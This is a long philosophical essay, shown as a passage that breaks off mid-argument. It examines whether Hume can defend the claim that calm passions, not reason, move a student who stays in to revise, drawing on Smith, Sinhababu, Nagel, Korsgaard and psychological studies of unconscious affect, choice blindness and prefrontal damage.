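Qu does not object to describing a thing by what it does, as long as that is not the whole description. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives elementary particles their mass, but also as a vibration of a certain field at high energies. If it turned out that tiny fairies were weighing the particles down, physicists would conclude that something other than the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. Their claim is not empty, because it could have turned out false, and they tested it by experiment instead of settling it in advance.

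A Humean can treat desire in the same way, by describing it further and then checking whether whatever moves people fits the description. But Qu thinks this doesn't help with the student. He argues that both sides expect whatever moved her to play the same role, so we can tell a desire from a belief only by how it feels, and to her it feels like a belief. He is too quick to conclude that feeling is the only test. Desires and beliefs might also differ in effects other than setting ends, and we could check those.

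### The best answer open to Smith

Smith could say that he never meant his thesis as a causal claim. Qu reads *The Moral Problem* as saying that desires explain an action by showing what it was for, rather than what brought it about, so he sets Smith's theory aside and directs the dilemma at Bricke. However, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that the motivating states in the earlier book explain actions "teleologically and causally". Hume also needed a causal claim, because he was arguing about what could produce an impulse strong enough to stop a passion.

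A better answer is that Smith puts more into "desire" than Stroud did. Holton sees evidence of this in Smith's treatment of "besires", states that some philosophers think are like beliefs and desires at once, as a moral judgement might be. If "desire" meant anything that gets a person to act, Smith could simply have counted besires as desires. He argued instead that they are impossible, since no state can have both directions of fit. Holton is not convinced, because the two directions of fit belong to different contents and so don't conflict. The belief that racism is wrong should match the fact that it is wrong, but the desire that goes with it is for there to be less racism. In Holton's view, Smith is left with the argument that besires would explain nothing extra. But Holton is surely right that Smith took himself to be denying something that could have been true.

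Smith's recent work suggests what the extra content might be. He says that an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, consists of both "affective and motivational dispositions". A person with such a desire tends to be pleased when she imagines the thing and to act in ways she believes will bring it about. According to Smith, coherence requires anyone with the first tendency to have the second, which suggests that people can have one without the other.

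On this account, if the student wants to do well for its own sake, she should enjoy the thought of doing well, and nobody could infer that just from the fact that she revised. The claim that such a desire moved her is therefore not trivial. It also doesn't rule out other causes in advance, provided Smith leaves open whether everything that moves people has both parts. But then his definition no longer guarantees Hume's thesis, so he can escape the dilemma only by making the thesis once again a claim about what people are actually like, which has to be checked.

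Smith can also explain why the student reports no desire. He recalls arguing with Philip Pettit in 1990 that when someone helps a person in need, a desire to help and a belief about how to do it cause the action but stay in the background, while the helper attends to the other person's need. The student, likewise, thinks about the test and the chapters she doesn't know, not about her own desire to pass. Unlike Hume's explanation, this one doesn't require her to confuse a faint feeling with reasoning, but it too gives no evidence that she had the desire.

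### Simplicity and the fourth rule

Qu defends Hume's thesis as a claim about what people are like, beginning with how these cases feel. Some students in this position would report a faint desire to stay in and study, which gives Hume at least a little evidence. Others would say that a belief moved them, and Hume has to reply that they have misclassified what they felt. Qu suggests that some people are better judges of this than others. He cites John Immerwahr's reading of Hume's essay "Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion", on which Hume was praising people who are sensitive to their calm passions. But we would need a way to identify the sensitive students that doesn't depend on whether they report the desire. Qu's defence does not rely on these students. He grants for the sake of argument that how these cases feel favours the rationalist on the whole, and argues that Hume's theory is still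 defensible overall.

To compare the theories, he puts them into logical form. Let Mx mean that x sets a person's end and moves her to pursue it, Px that x is a passion, and Rx that x is reason.

- **Hume:** for every x, Mx → Px
- **Rationalist:** for every x, Mx → (Px or Rx)

Qu judges the two theories by three standards that he finds in Hume's remarks on method: fit with observation, simplicity and how much a theory explains. The rationalist does better on fit, because of cases like the student's. Hume's theory is simpler, since it has one kind of motive instead of two and needs no special faculty of practical reason. Qu thinks it also explains more, because the rationalist leaves this faculty mysterious, while Hume explains calm passions partly by custom, which he had already used to explain much else. Qu knows of no fixed rule for weighing the standards, and he claims only that Hume could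 reasonably prefer his own theory despite some awkward cases.

Hume's formula is also riskier than the rationalist's. It entails the rationalist's, because if every motive is a passion, then every motive is either a passion or reason. To disagree with Hume, the rationalist has to add that reason sometimes sets an end. One real example would prove that claim and refute Hume's thesis, but no number of people acting from passion would refute the rationalist. Hume's theory is simpler because it rules out more, so if he is wrong about the student, his theory is false.

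Simplicity also favours Hume less than Qu suggests. Both sides accept that reason exists, and a rationalist may say that reason can set ends as well as discover truths. This gives reason another power but doesn't add a new faculty. Hume's theory has fewer kinds of motive, but it attributes more motives to people, since he has to credit the student with a desire that the rationalist can do without.

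Qu treats the awkward cases as outliers. A theory can tolerate a few observations that don't fit, but Hume's own examples are too common to be outliers. He used calm passions to explain hard work, justice, impartiality and care for one's future, which make up a large part of adult life.

In the second *Enquiry*, Hume rejected the theory that people act only from self-love, which is simpler than his own, and blamed it on a "love of simplicity, which has been the source of much false reasoning". Defenders of that theory could always say that a kind person had overlooked her own selfish motive. This did not persuade Hume, because kindness looks like a motive of its own. A rationalist can likewise say that the student's judgement looks like a motive of its own.

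Qu's other argument uses Hume's fourth rule for judging causes and effects (*Treatise* 1.3.15), which says that a given cause always has the same effect and a given effect always has the same cause. Qu takes Hume to mean the deepest cause, so the second half of the rule can hold even though a match and a lightning strike can both start a fire. The deepest cause of both fires is heat together with something that burns. By this rule, Hume's theory is better because it gives a single cause for setting ends, while the rationalist gives two and would have to find something deeper that reason and passion share. Qu considers the reply that being moved by reason and being moved by passion are different effects, but he sees no principled basis for separating them when people behave in much the same way in both cases.

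The rule supports looking for a common cause, but it does not show that the cause is a passion. Suppose someone had only ever seen fires lit with matches, and then came across a tree that lightning had set alight. She would be wrong to conclude that there must have been a match nobody noticed. Heat caused both kinds of fire, and she would find that out by studying both.

Qu argues that once a theory is strong enough, we may use it to reinterpret observations that don't fit. Hume did this with the qualities he called "monkish virtues", which include humility. He had concluded from many examples that virtues are qualities useful or agreeable to oneself or others. He thought the monkish qualities were neither, so he moved them to the list of vices, although many people then regarded them as virtues and many still admire humility. Qu sees the same method in Hume's treatment of people who say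 that reason moved them. The comparison is fair, but it will reassure only readers who think Hume was right about humility.

Qu concludes that these considerations at least mitigate the charge, even if they do not refute it, and that seems right. They show that Hume was not unreasonable, but neither were the astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan to explain an orbit that didn't fit their theory of gravity. The theory was simple and powerful, and the same method had recently succeeded, but the astronomers still needed to observe the planet.

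### Other marks of desire

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) defends Hume's thesis as a truth about human beings only. He accepts that there could be creatures that beliefs alone can move, so he does not rule out any cause in advance. He also answers critics who accuse Humeans of switching between two meanings of "desire". If a desire is any state that moves people when combined with a belief about means, Hume's thesis is true but dull, and if it is something more, these critics think the thesis is false. Sinhababu chooses the stronger meaning and argues that the thesis is still true.

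Sinhababu holds that a desire does more than move people to act. It also pleases them when they vividly imagine getting what they want or learn that they are more likely to get it, and displeases them in the opposite cases. It directs their attention too, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie, not the grain of the wooden table. Vivid images of the object strengthen all these effects, an idea he takes from Hume. He counts aversions as desires, though they feel different. Someone who wants a good meal is delighted or disappointed, while someone who wants not to miss a flight is anxious or relieved.

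The student may therefore have been averse to failing. People sometimes use "desire" only for the kind that brings delight, so she could sincerely deny having any desire to revise and yet feel sick whenever she thought about her results. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) also explains the feeling of obligation as an effect of aversion. A person who takes promises seriously becomes anxious when it seems she will have to break one. She keeps thinking about the person she made it to, and is relieved if she finds a way to keep it. We should expect these effects from an aversion, and a belief about duty alone would not obviously have them, though rationalists have treated the feeling of obligation as a sign that something other than desire is at work.

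Sinhababu also explains how a strong desire can cause an action without any noticeable feeling. He gives the example of his own aversion to being naked in public. He feels uncomfortable when he vividly imagines it, though there is nothing he needs to do. The same aversion makes him put his clothes on in the morning, when he feels nothing. A belief about how to satisfy a desire is enough to turn it into action, but the feelings come from news or vivid images. The student had such a belief when she sat down with her books, but nothing she heard that evening changed her chances very much, and her notes didn't give her a vivid image of success.

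Hume's claim about her can be tested because desire is connected to pleasure. Sinhababu holds that the pleasure of good news is roughly proportional to the strength of the desire multiplied by the rise in the probability that it will be satisfied. Suppose, ignoring vividness, that the strength of a motive depends on the same product, using the rise in probability that the action would cause. Suppose also that her desire to enjoy the party has a strength of 10, and that she is certain to enjoy it if she goes and cannot if she stays in. Her motive to go then has a strength of 10 × 1 = 10. If revising raises her chance of passing from 60% to 80%, her motive to revise is only a fifth as strong as her desire to pass. That desire must therefore have a strength of more than 50 for her motive to revise to be stronger than her motive to go.

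Suppose she learns, before she starts studying, that the teacher has cancelled the test and passed everyone. Her chance of passing rises by 40 percentage points, so her pleasure should be more than 50 × 0.4 = 20. That is over twice what she would feel on hearing that a party she thought was cancelled was certain to go ahead. If she hardly reacted, that would be evidence against the desire Hume attributes to her. The figures are invented, and Hume might not accept that pleasure is proportional to the strength of the desire, since he thought that custom can quiet a passion without weakening it. But a desire that strong should show in some situations, even if she felt nothing while studying.

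A rationalist may reply that the judgement "I ought to revise" could itself direct attention and make good news pleasant. Sinhababu answers that his own theory is simpler, because the rationalist's keeps desires and also gives some beliefs all the properties of desires. This appeal to simplicity is more convincing than Qu's because it comes after both sides have agreed on what they can observe in her, which is a state that pleased her, worried her, held her attention and sent her to her desk. The rationalist can still ask whether a judgement produced that state.

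The account is most vulnerable where people act without any of these marks. Holton describes Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. We hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Sinhababu says that purely compulsive behaviour is not intentional action, and so does not count against Hume's thesis. This is plausible for the radios, but if Sinhababu said the same whenever the marks were missing, he would again be making the thesis true by definition. Suppose that a student calmly revised all evening, could explain why, and showed no pleasure, anxiety or special attention towards anything her revision might achieve or prevent. Nobody would think that she had revised compulsively, so Sinhababu would have to admit that she was a counterexample.

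### What would count as independent evidence

Independent evidence for a calm desire has to come from something other than the action the desire is supposed to explain. The student's revising does not count, and neither does her remark the next day that she must have wanted to pass, if she is only inferring this from what she did.

Observations from the week before the party would be better. She might look up whenever someone mentioned the exam, or be disproportionately pleased by a good mark on a practice paper. She didn't yet know about the party, so nobody could have inferred these signs from her choice. Hume's account of what makes a passion violent suggests another test. If an official mistakenly told her that she could not sit the exam, a calm desire to pass should turn into alarm. A belief that passing would be good for her does not by itself predict alarm. Some of her distress might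 come from the unfairness, so we would have to compare it with her reaction to an equally unfair mistake about something she didn't care about.

Even clear signs of a desire would not show that it caused her to revise. As with Clara, we would need a comparison, here with students who agree that they ought to revise but don't care about the result. We can use Sinhababu's marks to identify those students, provided we look for the marks before anyone chooses. If many students stayed in and worked even though they showed no sign of any desire that revising would serve, Hume could save his thesis only by attributing to them a desire with none of the marks of one. The charge that he made up the appeal to calm passions to save his theory would then be correct.

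## What experiments show about motives people do not feel

The reluctant student and Hume disagree about what happened in her mind when she stayed in to revise. Psychologists can investigate disagreements like this, but Hume's reply combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. A motive can move a person who does not notice it.
2. People can be sincerely wrong about what moved them.
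3. Nobody acts without a passion, not even people who say that reason moved them.

One clear case of each would show that people can fail to notice their motives and can be wrong about them. But no number of cases could prove that people never act without a passion. The closest thing to a test is to observe what people do when they seem to lack the relevant passion.

### Masked faces and an unfamiliar drink

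Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tried to produce an emotional reaction that people would not feel but that would change what they did. Thirty-nine students rated their thirst and then judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, the computer flashed another one for 16 milliseconds. In the main test, the hidden faces shown to each student were all happy, all neutral or all angry. The students then rated their mood and helped themselves to a fruit-flavoured drink, in either order.

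By the researchers' estimates, thirsty students poured 79 millilitres and drank 46 after happy faces, and poured 37 and drank 12 after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty, or on anyone's reported mood. In a separate test, students had to say which of two faces had just flashed. They were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and rated the drink. Thirsty students wanted about another half cup after happy faces, but only another sip or two after angry ones. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight away would have paid 38 cents a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones.

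These results are some evidence for unnoticed influences on action, but the students knew about the desire that made them drink. They had said they were thirsty, and in the second experiment they could say how much more they wanted. They were unaware only of their reaction to the faces, which made this desire stronger or weaker, whereas the reluctant student reports no desire to revise at all. A rationalist can add that none of these students thought they drank because of reason. Unnoticed influence makes the mistake Hume describes possible, but it doesn't show that people make it every time they credit reason.

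We also can't tell from the mood ratings whether the students felt nothing or felt something too faint to report. Hume classed passions among impressions, so his account requires that the students felt something, even if only faintly.

### Has the result held up?

The experiments were small, and the faces had no significant effect in a later round of trials. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018) repeated the pouring task with 50 students. They drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, whether or not the faces were visible. Thirst increased the effect on drinking but not on pouring. In a second experiment with 48 students, people also drank more after pleasant pictures of objects and scenes than after unpleasant ones, but this time thirst made no difference. This was a partial replication by the laboratory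 that ran the original study. It again found no effect on mood, though Winkielman and Gogolushko warned that showing there was none would require much larger samples.

Some of the research behind the drinking study now looks doubtful. In 1993 Murphy and Zajonc reported that hidden smiles and frowns changed how much people liked Chinese characters. *Unconscious emotions* (2021), a critical post on a research psychologist's blog, Replication Index, reports that only 16 people saw the hidden faces in their first experiment, yet all four comparisons narrowly reached statistical significance. The blogger thinks selective reporting is a likely explanation, and describes failing to get similar effects with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets. The post does not discuss the drinking study, which used a modified version of the same method.

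Psychologists also disagree about whether people can react emotionally to a face they have not consciously seen. *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?* (Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer, 2025) disputes a 2015 paper's claim that they cannot. Participants classified visible faces as angry or sad after a hidden face had flashed for 40 milliseconds. The hidden face affected their responses even in trials where they said they had not seen it. In a later experiment, which also asked for a visibility rating after every trial, the effect disappeared and responses became much slower. Wentura and his colleagues think the rating task changed how people approached the experiment.

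Researchers often conclude that people processed a stimulus unconsciously because it affected them even though they could not detect it better than chance. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, which reanalyses 16 brain-imaging studies, calls this a fallacy because the researchers never directly compare how sensitive their two measures are. The awareness test may simply have been less sensitive than the measure of the stimulus's effect. Similarly, the drinking study found an effect on drinking and none on mood, but reported no test of whether the effect on drinking was larger. It acknowledges that it might have missed a change in mood.

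Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, accept that strong claims about unconscious emotion need careful measurement and replication. They also suggest that the faces in the drinking study may have changed how good the drink seemed, so that people noticed this quality in the drink but no feeling in themselves. This alternative interpretation would suit a defender of Hume, since the student likewise attends to her test and not to her desire to pass. But the 2005 results support it only partly, because happy faces made thirsty students want the drink more and offer to pay more for it, but did not make them rate it as more delicious.

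### Wanting, liking and habit

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, had argued from animal experiments that wanting something and liking it depend on different brain systems. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating on their own, but when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats made the same facial expressions of enjoyment as healthy ones. Addicts can show the opposite pattern. Zhang and Winkielman note that a drug cue can capture an addict's attention and draw him towards the drug without giving him any conscious pleasure.

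Berridge's work gives Hume some support, because it shows that the strength of a motive need not match the pleasure it brings. But an addict's craving is usually violent in Hume's sense, and the addict is well aware of it, so wanting without liking is not an example of an unnoticed motive. It also makes independent evidence of a calm desire harder to find. Sinhababu's test relied on how pleased people are by good news, and someone who strongly wanted a thing but no longer enjoyed it might fail that test.

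An experiment by Shaham and Aviezer, which Zhang and Winkielman describe, is closer to Hume's view that custom can quiet a passion without weakening it. Participants repeatedly saw happy and angry body postures against coloured backgrounds, and had to frown whenever a particular colour appeared. They frowned faster when the colour came with an angry posture, and this advantage did not shrink with repetition, but happy postures gave them less and less pleasure. The influence on behaviour lasted while a feeling faded, as Hume would expect. However, the feeling that faded was pleasure at happy postures, while the lasting influence came from angry ones, so the experiment did not follow a single passion as it became calmer. It also measured a slight change in the speed of a frown, not sustained behaviour such as an evening's revision.

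Bodily signs of emotion can also occur without the feeling. In another study that Zhang and Winkielman discuss, researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. Eight participants showed changes such as a faster heartbeat, but only one reported being afraid. This suggests that people do not always feel their emotional reactions, though a faster heartbeat is not itself a motive to act.

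### Reasons for choices people did not make

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) presents the classic evidence that people misreport what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by relying on a widely shared theory about what causes such behaviour, without observing the cause in themselves.

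This resembles Hume's account of how a careless observer comes to credit reason, except that Hume attributed the mistake to a similarity of feeling. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. If they looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better, they would usually end up on the right without caring where the stockings lay. Asking them about position would then not reveal the rule they were following, which they might have been able to report.

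Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants did not comment on 87% of these swaps at the time, and that some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson's group called this "choice blindness". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version in Singapore in which participants detected 16.9% of the swaps, close to the original 13%.

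If a man says he chose a woman for her smile, but the woman he chose was not smiling, her smile cannot be why he chose her. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. An invented reason can sound just like a true one, so this similarity doesn't show that people make up their reasons for genuine choices too.

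A recent study makes the original result less striking. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many participants notice the swap and say nothing. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected, which suggests surprise.

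Ten of the 41 never objected, but all ten later said they had noticed the swaps. Nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them, although they had not chosen it. They were going along with the experimenter rather than being wrong about themselves.

Some people probably do miss the swap. When Grassi and colleagues tested 23 other participants with black-and-white faces, they later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep quiet during a card trick for different reasons than they would at a computer. Their study shows that silence is poor evidence of a mistake, but it does not rule out that some people in Johansson's experiment were mistaken.

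Hume thought that a careful observer could tell a calm passion from reason, and one version of the experiment gives that idea some support. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, a trained interviewer helped some participants describe how they had made their choice before they saw the swapped photograph. These participants detected about 80% of the swaps. People can evidently learn more about a choice by attending to it carefully. But the interviewer helped them recall which face they had picked and how, and nobody checked whether careful attention would reveal a desire behind a judgement.

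None of these experiments showed anyone making the mistake Hume described, which is to take a desire for a conclusion of reason. The experiments also make it harder to trust reports that favour Hume. If people explain their actions using a common theory, a student who believes that everyone acts from desire may say that she wanted to pass when in fact her judgement moved her. To support Hume, researchers would have to show that people tend to err in one direction, by crediting reason when a desire moved them.

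### Patients who know better

To test whether people ever act without a passion, we would like to observe someone who knows what she ought to do but doesn't care. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, come close. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a man he called Elliot, who lost tissue there during an operation for a tumour. Elliot remained intelligent, and in the laboratory he could list ways of handling a social problem, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. But he could no longer keep a job or manage his money, and he said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. In one test, after listing a good set of options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

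Damasio proposed that people normally attach bodily feelings to the options they consider, and that these feelings steer them away from bad choices. In 1997 he, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with a card game. Two of the four decks paid well but lost money in the long run, while the other two paid less but made money overall. Ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and started to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Six patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from those decks.

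Those three patients are the best evidence here for Hume. They had a true belief about which decks would lose money, and presumably would have said they preferred to win, yet the belief did not guide their choices. A rationalist can answer that the injury may have damaged both the patients' feelings and reason's ability to move them. If a man with a severed nerve cannot lift his arm, it doesn't follow that his decisions never moved it. The patients also differ from the student because they fail to do what they judge best. The threat to Hume's thesis comes from people who do what they judge best without any passion.

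Researchers have also disputed how to interpret the experiment. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well. This weakens the claim that unconscious feelings guided them, but it does not explain the patients' behaviour. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. Their problem may therefore have been changing their choices after losses, rather than lacking a feeling about the future.

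Damasio also reports that Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort his documents, which complicates the case. If Elliot had almost no passions, it is unclear what kept him at it. Hume would have to say that some mild desire remained, perhaps for order, and a rationalist would want evidence of it.

In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used such patients to argue against motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated, at least slightly, to do it. She argued that these patients make ordinary moral judgements but are not moved by them, as their behaviour and their lack of skin response to emotional pictures suggest. If she is right, moral judgements do not guarantee motivation, which counts against rationalists who think they do, but not necessarily against those who say only that such judgements sometimes move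 people. It could also count against Hume if he thought that moral judgements are feelings that motivate us directly, though Cohon denies that he did.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the evidence does not show that patients make the relevant judgements. Elliot was in a laboratory, answering questions about imaginary people. To be a counterexample, he would have to judge in a real situation that he himself ought to act, and then feel no pull to do so. Perhaps he never made that judgement. Sweating is also a crude measure of motivation, since people routinely act on their desires without sweating.

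### Alarms and weights

There is evidence that the patients' moral judgements are not entirely normal either. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of pushing one person to his death to save several others, although they answered most other questions normally. A feeling of horror seems to stop most people from approving, and the patients seem to have lacked it.

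In *Multi-system Moral Psychology* (2010), Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Joshua Greene suggested that emotion contributes not only to the judgement that the push is wrong but also to the judgement, reached by counting lives, that it is right. An alarm-like emotion rules out the push, however many people it would save. A quieter emotion works like a currency, giving each good or bad result a weight that a person can add to others or trade off. Adding up the weights takes reasoning, but a person who didn't care whether anyone died would have no weights to add.

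The quieter emotion is very close to a calm passion. Someone who weighs five deaths against one would probably say that reason led her to her answer. If Cushman and his colleagues are right, she would be overlooking the concern for life that made the deaths matter to her. Their proposal is a modern version of Hume's view that people mistake calm passions for reason. But it is mainly a theory about moral judgement, and the student's choice to revise may not be a moral one.

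The argument for the quieter emotion is also largely Hume's, that calculation alone gives nobody a reason to care about the result. A rationalist who thinks people can just see that a death is bad, and act on that, will not accept it without further evidence. Koenigs's patients could provide some. They counted lives despite their blunted emotions, so if Cushman and his colleagues are right, the quieter emotion must have survived the injury. Researchers could test this by looking for Sinhababu's marks of desire in the patients, such as relief at the news that a rescue had succeeded.

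## Whether reason could produce the calm desire itself

Even if psychologists found signs of a calm desire in everyone who acts, Hume's thesis that passions set our ends would not follow, because a desire can accompany an action without having set its end. The student who stays in to revise, for example, may have come to want to revise because she judged that she ought to. Her desire would then be real, calm and easy to overlook, as Hume said, but reason would have produced it.

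According to PhilPapers, some rationalists admit that nobody does anything intentionally without first wanting to do it, but think that a belief can produce the desire directly. On their view, a woman who comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to give $200 to Oxfam may want to give it simply because she believes this.

### Motivated desires

The best-known argument for this possibility is in Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by deliberating. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* gives the example of someone who wants a good time tonight and therefore wants to go to the cinema.

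Hume can accept motivated desires of this kind, and he described them himself. He wrote that when he wills an action as a means to some good, his willing is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action once he learns that it won't bring about the good. For example, someone wants to go to the cinema because they want to have a good time. Nagel asked whether there is always another desire behind a motivated one, and Hume's view requires that there is.

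Nagel thought that people accept this answer too easily because they can truthfully say of anyone who acts that she wanted something. Applied to the student, his argument runs:

1. She revises because she believes that revising will help her pass.
2. It follows that she wants to pass, since we say this of anyone who intentionally pursues a goal.
3. If we credit her with the desire only because she is pursuing the goal, then whatever explains the pursuit also explains the desire.
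4. That explanation may or may not include a further desire. She may be pursuing the goal because she sees a reason to.

Nagel concluded that the desire is "only a logically necessary condition" and need not have contributed anything to her going to her desk.

This makes the desire sound like just a way of describing her behaviour. Soon afterwards, though, Nagel wrote of desires that a person "necessarily experiences in acting". Piper's later book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* finds his text ambiguous about what motivated desires are. But a rationalist can oppose Hume without denying that desires cause actions. If the student's judgement produced her desire, and the desire then made her go to her desk, a passion moved her towards an end set by reason. This version is easier to defend because it fits all the evidence that desires affect what people do.

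### Concern for one's own future

Nagel's main example was prudence. If someone will have reason to speak Italian on a holiday next summer, she has reason to start learning it now. A Humean explains her lessons by a present desire for her own future good, which Hume's general appetite to good provides. Nagel thought instead that a person who regards the present as only one time among others in her life can see that her later reasons matter now, and that seeing this makes her want to learn Italian.

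The philosopher Philippa Foot, who endorsed Nagel's argument in 1972, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. She thought his desire to avoid hunger could not be the basis of his reason for shopping.

Nagel also argued that it would be absurd if only present desires gave people reasons. As MacIntosh (2001) summarises Nagel's argument in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, a person might then have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want later, or might have reason to do today what she expects to have reason to undo. In one of Nagel's examples, a man suddenly wants to become a policeman when he turns thirty-five, although he doesn't expect to want it then or to have any other reason for it. Nagel thought the man should treat the desire as a nervous symptom and get rid of it.

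Another example is a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) explains that Humeans cannot simply disregard present desires for future things, because their account of prudence depends on them. It argues that Humeans can make sense of both prudence and the persimmon desire. MacIntosh replies that a rational person's present desires limit which new ones she can rationally acquire, so some of the conflicts Nagel feared could not arise for her. He thinks demanding more prudence than this would fail to respect the reasons she has now.

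Most of this dispute does not bear on Hume's view, because it concerns what people have reason to do, and Hume held that no end is contrary to reason. Nagel's examples count against a theory of rational action that Hume did not hold. Nagel's account of where prudent desires come from does compete with Hume's, but the example of a strange wish about a birthday gives us little reason to prefer it.

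### Does the desire do any work?

Pigden thinks Nagel's argument fails and that several leading philosophers have relied on it too heavily. John McDowell used it to argue that a person's view of the facts can be enough to move her. Jonathan Dancy went further and treated all desires as mere consequences of being moved.

Pigden replies that "John is a son" implies that John had parents, since by definition every son has or has had parents. His parents were still among the causes of his existence. Similarly, even if "she revised in order to pass" implies "she wanted to pass", the want may have been an indispensable cause of her revising. If Nagel meant his third step to show that the desire did nothing, the inference is therefore unjustified.

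Nagel may have meant only to stop Humeans from proving their thesis by analysing the word "desire". Pigden agrees that no such proof works, but adds that this leaves open whether reason can in fact produce a desire. Reason may be unable to do so even if the concept of desire allows it, just as pigs can't fly even though nothing in the concept of a pig rules out flight.

He also tested whether people ordinarily think of desires as causes, by giving a questionnaire to 139 first-year students at Otago University in New Zealand and Oxford Brookes University in England. In one question, Alice flips a switch because she believes it will turn on the light. At Otago, 89% said a desire for light caused her to flip it, as did 72% at Oxford Brookes. In another, two traffic officers both think it wrong to take bribes, but Simon takes one and Soraya refuses. Fewer students, 71% at Otago and 66% at Oxford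 Brookes, agreed that Simon acted from a stronger desire for money and Soraya from a stronger desire to do her duty.

Soraya resembles the reluctant student more than Alice does, so the lower agreement in her case is interesting. But students had to judge two people and the strength of four desires at once, which may be why more of them hesitated. In any case, the survey was about how people think of desire, and it can't show what causes anyone to act.

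Pigden's comparison shows that the student's desire may be a genuine cause, but not that it was the first cause, since John's parents had causes too. A rationalist can accept that the desire made her go to her desk and still say that a judgement produced the desire.

### Korsgaard on where the doubt begins

Christine Korsgaard's article "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) challenges Hume's grounds for doubting that a judgement could produce a calm desire. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that she distinguished two doubts about reason. Content scepticism is doubt that reason can tell us what to pursue, rather than only how to get it. Motivational scepticism is doubt that reason can move us. Korsgaard argued that the second doubt always depends on the first. If reason can only identify means, it will move only people who already want the end. But if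 some principles of reason tell us what to pursue, they will move us insofar as we are rational.

Korsgaard's argument addresses the weakest part of Hume's case. Hume considered only demonstration and reasoning about causes, so if there is also reasoning about what to pursue, he left it out. But her argument does not show that such reasoning exists, and a Humean can fairly ask for an example.

Korsgaard also argued from cases Hume accepted. We can imagine a creature that works out how to get what it wants but is never moved by its conclusions. Human beings usually are moved, so there must be more to us than desires and an ability to trace causes. Korsgaard thought that we also have to respond rationally to the connection between means and end, and that people sometimes fail to. Someone may want an end, see an obvious way to achieve it, and do nothing because of rage, grief or illness. She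 called this "true irrationality". On her reading, Hume has to say that this person doesn't really want the end, or wants something else more.

Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reason sometimes fails to move people but never how it succeeds. She had said that a rational person needs no special mechanism to believe the conclusion of a sound argument, and likewise needs none to be moved by a reason. Russell thinks the comparison fails because acting changes the world in a way that believing does not. He compares the problem to fire, where dampness may explain why an object did not catch light but not how a flame makes anything burn.

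Hume's objection is strong if reason has to move the body directly, but weaker if the rationalist agrees that a calm desire comes between reason and action. That desire can move the body as Hume's desires do, so the rationalist has to explain only how a judgement produces a desire. Hume could hardly insist on a mechanism for that, since he gave none by which the prospect of pleasure makes us want something. He can still ask whether we ever observe a judgement producing a desire that no earlier concern explains.

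### Reasoning extends a concern already present

Hume would first reply that we never observe reason producing a desire, because reasoning only directs a concern we already have. The student wants what passing will bring her, and reasoning extends that concern to passing and then to revising. On this view, tracing any of Nagel's motivated desires back far enough leads to an unmotivated one.

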